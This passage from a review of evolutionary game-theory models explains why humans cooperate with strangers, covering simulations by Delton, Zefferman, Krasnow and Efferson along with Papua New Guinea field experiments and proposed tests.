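If *q* is the chance that the encounter will be repeated, cooperating is better when 17*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, or when *q* is above 1/18 (about 5.6 percent). But the partner may defect, and then cooperating loses 1 unit whether or not the encounter is repeated. So cooperating is better only when *q* multiplied by the chance that the partner cooperates in a repeated encounter is above 1/18.

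In the simulations, each of 500 agents saw a cue that was usually higher in repeated encounters, and correctly inferred from it whether the encounter was more likely to be repeated or one-shot. Agents in the first generation almost always cooperated if they believed the encounter was probably repeated, and almost never if they believed it was probably one-shot. Selection could then change how often agents cooperated given each belief. These are some of the results after 10,000 generations, with half of all encounters one-shot:

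| Average rounds in a repeated encounter | Chance that an agent who believes "one-shot" is wrong | How often such an agent cooperates anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 87% |
| 10 | 16% | 96% |
| 10 | 7% | 47% |

The last figure, 47 percent, may be due in good part to chance. When the probability of being wrong is 7 percent, an agent gains only about 0.1 units by cooperating, so selection is weak. Even a tendency that had no effect on payoffs would drift between 0 and 100 percent.

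In a second set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but selection could change how much evidence they needed before concluding that an encounter was one-shot. They evolved to need a great deal of evidence. In one example, they cooperated in about 60 percent of the encounters that really were one-shot and defected in only 1 percent of the repeated ones.

The model addresses two of Fehr and Henrich's objections. Agents in the first set of simulations correctly believe that an encounter is probably one-shot and cooperate anyway, so subjects who sincerely believed the instructions could do the same. The model also doesn't require strangers to have been rare. Delton and colleagues think that even 10 percent of encounters being one-shot is about ten times too high for hunter-gatherers. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the !Kung evidence, but their simulations included shares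 as high as 90 percent. One-shot cooperation failed to evolve mainly where cooperation brought little benefit in repeated encounters either.

The model doesn't explain why so many people in experiments give nothing no matter what their partner does, since selection pushes all its agents towards the same tendency. It also leaves out punishment. It differs from Guttman's account, in which opportunists know when a relationship will end and defect in the last stage.

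### Whether a first defection ends the relationship

Delton and colleagues' agents could only play Tit-for-Tat or defect forever. An agent that began by defecting could never switch to cooperating, which is why a wrong guess was so harmful. McNally and Tanner suggested adding hesitant agents, who defect at first but may cooperate later. In *Reply to McNally and Tanner* (2011), Delton and colleagues accepted that this might weaken selection for generosity, but maintained that selection would still favor it.

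Zefferman tested this by rebuilding the model with other strategies. His most damaging version added Tit-for-Two-Tats, which defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row, and a hesitant strategy, which defects in round one, cooperates in round two, and then keeps cooperating until its partner defects.

With the payoffs above, a hesitant agent who meets Tit-for-Two-Tats gets 3 in the first round and can expect 18 from the later ones, for a total of 21, compared with 20 for cooperating throughout. Against Tit-for-Tat, the same agent gets only about 4.5, because its first defection provokes retaliation and the relationship collapses. So an agent does better by hesitating if its partner forgives. The partner also benefits from forgiving, since a Tit-for-Two-Tats player gets 17 with a hesitant partner and a Tit-for-Tat player gets less than 1. Forgiving agents therefore replace Tit-for-Tat,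 and hesitant agents then take advantage of them.

Zefferman calculated how often first-round cooperation would be stable if agents had no cue about whether an encounter was one-shot or repeated, which is when a bias towards cooperating should help most. With the original two strategies, it was stable in more than four fifths of 250 combinations of benefits, encounter lengths and shares of one-shot encounters. When he replaced permanent defectors with a simple repentant strategy, it was stable in 64 percent. With forgiving and hesitant agents, it was stable in none, and in his simulations these agents ended up defecting in the first round even when they had strong evidence that the encounter would be repeated.

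Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication*, presented Zefferman's work as support for their own. Zefferman reproduced their result with their two strategies, but his third version contradicts their claim that hesitant agents would not change the direction of selection. *Why humans might help strangers* (2015) also attributes the original result to Tit-for-Tat's unforgiving nature.

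Zefferman's choice of strategies is just as selective, and he acknowledges that the right mix of new strategies could overturn any of these outcomes. His analysis shows that repeated encounters don't guarantee generosity towards a new partner, as Fehr and Henrich had also noted, but not that such generosity is unlikely. How much a player loses by defecting at first depends on how readily real partners forgive and whether they can find somebody else.

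He differs on psychology, arguing that people do best if they learn the habits of the society they are born into, because repeated encounters can lead one society to cooperate and another to defect. Groups with cooperative habits then tend to displace others. This fits the large differences between the 16 cities that Herrmann and colleagues studied better than a single inherited bias does. Still, someone who learns at home to be kind to strangers and is then kind to one in a laboratory is also carrying over a habit from everyday life.

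### A little punishment from everyone

Krasnow and Delton describe a model of punishment that they published in 2015 with Cosmides and Tooby. Most earlier models treated each agent as either a punisher or a non-punisher, but this one let agents differ by degrees in how likely they were to punish. Willingness to punish evolved in groups of up to 25, the largest size they tried, even though agents could leave the punishing to others and groups could not compete with each other.

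Suppose a group of 25 has one free rider and a single chance to punish. If each of the other 24 members punishes with a probability of 10 percent, at least one will punish 92 percent of the time. The chance that nobody else punishes is 9 percent for any one member, so punishing is worthwhile if a reformed free rider would bring that member more than about 11 times what they lose by punishing. As the others become more willing to punish, the benefit needed to make punishing worthwhile rises, so willingness can settle at a modest level.

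The benefit can be large because punished agents in the model start to cooperate and the group stays together long enough to gain from their cooperation. As in Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model of coordinated punishment, punishers recoup their losses in later rounds. The model is therefore a good explanation of why the Partners in Zurich punished. The Perfect Strangers got nothing back from punishing, so for them Krasnow and Delton have to rely on the argument about contraception.

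They also cite evidence that punishment depends on cues our ancestors could have used to predict whether punishing would benefit them. People punish more when they expect the offender to mistreat them or those they value, when they can earn a reputation for defending themselves, and when they intend to cooperate with the offender later. These findings fit an instinct for bargaining, but they would also fit a population of strong reciprocators who care about their own interests too.

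Fudenberg and Pathak's hidden fines are harder for this account to explain. Anonymous laboratories are new, but punishment that its target never noticed could not have improved anyone's behaviour in the past either. An instinct for bargaining should therefore respond to whether the target finds out, yet subjects punished no less when the target would not learn of the fine until the end of the experiment. Defenders of the account would have to argue that a delayed announcement is enough to trigger the instinct, or that anger responds to other details of the situation but not to this one.

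### Repeated encounters and group competition together

Efferson, Bernhard, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, questioned whether repeated encounters lead to cooperation. In their model, agents play in pairs, and each has 1 unit per round. The first mover sends any part of it to the second mover, who receives double and can then send something back on the same terms. A strategy consists of an opening transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's last transfer.

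Three kinds of rule matter most. Escalators give more than they received until both players give everything, while de-escalators give less until both give nothing. Ambiguous reciprocators give more than they received when the transfer was small and less when it was large.

An example with two escalators shows why the third kind does so much damage. Both match a full transfer, but after receiving nothing, the first gives 0.4 and the second gives 0.8. In a population of escalators everybody gives everything and earns 2 per round, so selection favours neither rule and either can become common by chance. Suppose an ambiguous reciprocator gives 0.3 after receiving nothing and 0.7 after receiving a full transfer. Paired with the first escalator, it eventually earns about 1.92 per round, less than the escalators earn with each other. Paired with the second, it earns about 2.20. Ambiguous reciprocators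 can therefore invade if the population has drifted towards the second rule.

In simulations by Efferson and colleagues, cooperative strategies often spread under repeated play, but de-escalators then replaced them and cooperation disappeared. Cooperative strategies persisted only when the model excluded ambiguous reciprocity. Raising the number of interactions per pair from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference.

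Competition between groups did little better on its own. With one-shot games, cooperation evolved only if three conditions all held: few people moved between groups, the richer group nearly always won, and people moved before playing, so that a group kept what its members had gained. But when members of a group also played repeatedly, cooperation often rose far above the sum of what the two mechanisms achieved separately. Repeated play creates cooperative groups that are easy to disrupt, and competition favours those that haven't yet broken down. This worked even though differences between groups made up only 4 to 7 percent of the total variation in strategies.

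Agents in this combined model opened generously and escalated with members of their own group, but gave outsiders little and then de-escalated. Efferson and colleagues looked for the same pattern among the Ngenika and Perepka, two groups of farmers who live about 30 kilometres apart in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea and have no memory of fighting each other. Participants played the game once, anonymously, knowing only which group their partner belonged to. Each had five kina, roughly half a high daily wage for a labourer. Second movers stated what they would return for every amount they might receive.

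The 36 first movers paired with someone from their own group sent much more than the 37 paired with an outsider. Second movers escalated with insiders and de-escalated with outsiders, as the combined model predicts.

The experiment supports the combined model only if one accepts the argument about ambiguous reciprocity. Without ambiguous reciprocators, repeated play alone produces generous escalators, while one-shot play produces de-escalators. Somebody who treated insiders as future partners and outsiders as strangers would then behave as the participants did. Learned norms about one's own group could have the same effect. The simulations also omit punishment, the freedom to leave a stingy partner, and the uncertainty central to Delton and colleagues' model.

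Members of the same group always play repeatedly in the combined model, but Efferson and colleagues use it to predict what people do in a one-shot game. Their explanation therefore also relies on people carrying over a habit from lasting relationships, an idea that Fehr and Henrich argued against in 2003. The disagreement has narrowed to whether such a habit could have evolved without competition between groups.

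### Observations that would separate the accounts

People usually expect to see members of their own group again, which makes the two explanations hard to tell apart. An experiment could separate them by pairing people with an insider they will never meet again and with an outsider they will meet again. If people are generous because they might meet the recipient again, the outsider should receive more. In Efferson and colleagues' combined model, agents respond to group membership alone, so the insider should receive more.

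A second test would vary how valuable a stranger might be as a future partner, without changing what the helper gives up or how the stranger behaves. Delton and colleagues' simulations imply that people should be more generous when a relationship would be worth more. A strong reciprocator, as Fehr and Henrich define one, responds to what the stranger has done and has no reason to be more generous to a more valuable partner.

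Experimenters could also gradually strengthen the evidence that an encounter is one-shot. Delton and colleagues point out that telling subjects they are anonymous often doesn't make them more selfish, but that generosity falls when subjects can see for themselves that nobody could identify them. If generosity kept falling towards zero as the evidence improved, carry-over from repeated encounters would explain most of it. If it levelled off well above zero, the case for a separate preference would be stronger, though an instinct that no amount of evidence could override would produce the same result.

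Studying migrants is one way to test Zefferman's account. It predicts that people who move from a city where contributors are often punished to one where this is rare will gradually adopt their new neighbours' habits, and that their children will adopt them almost completely. An inherited bias towards cooperation, whether or not group competition helped to produce it, doesn't by itself predict this change.
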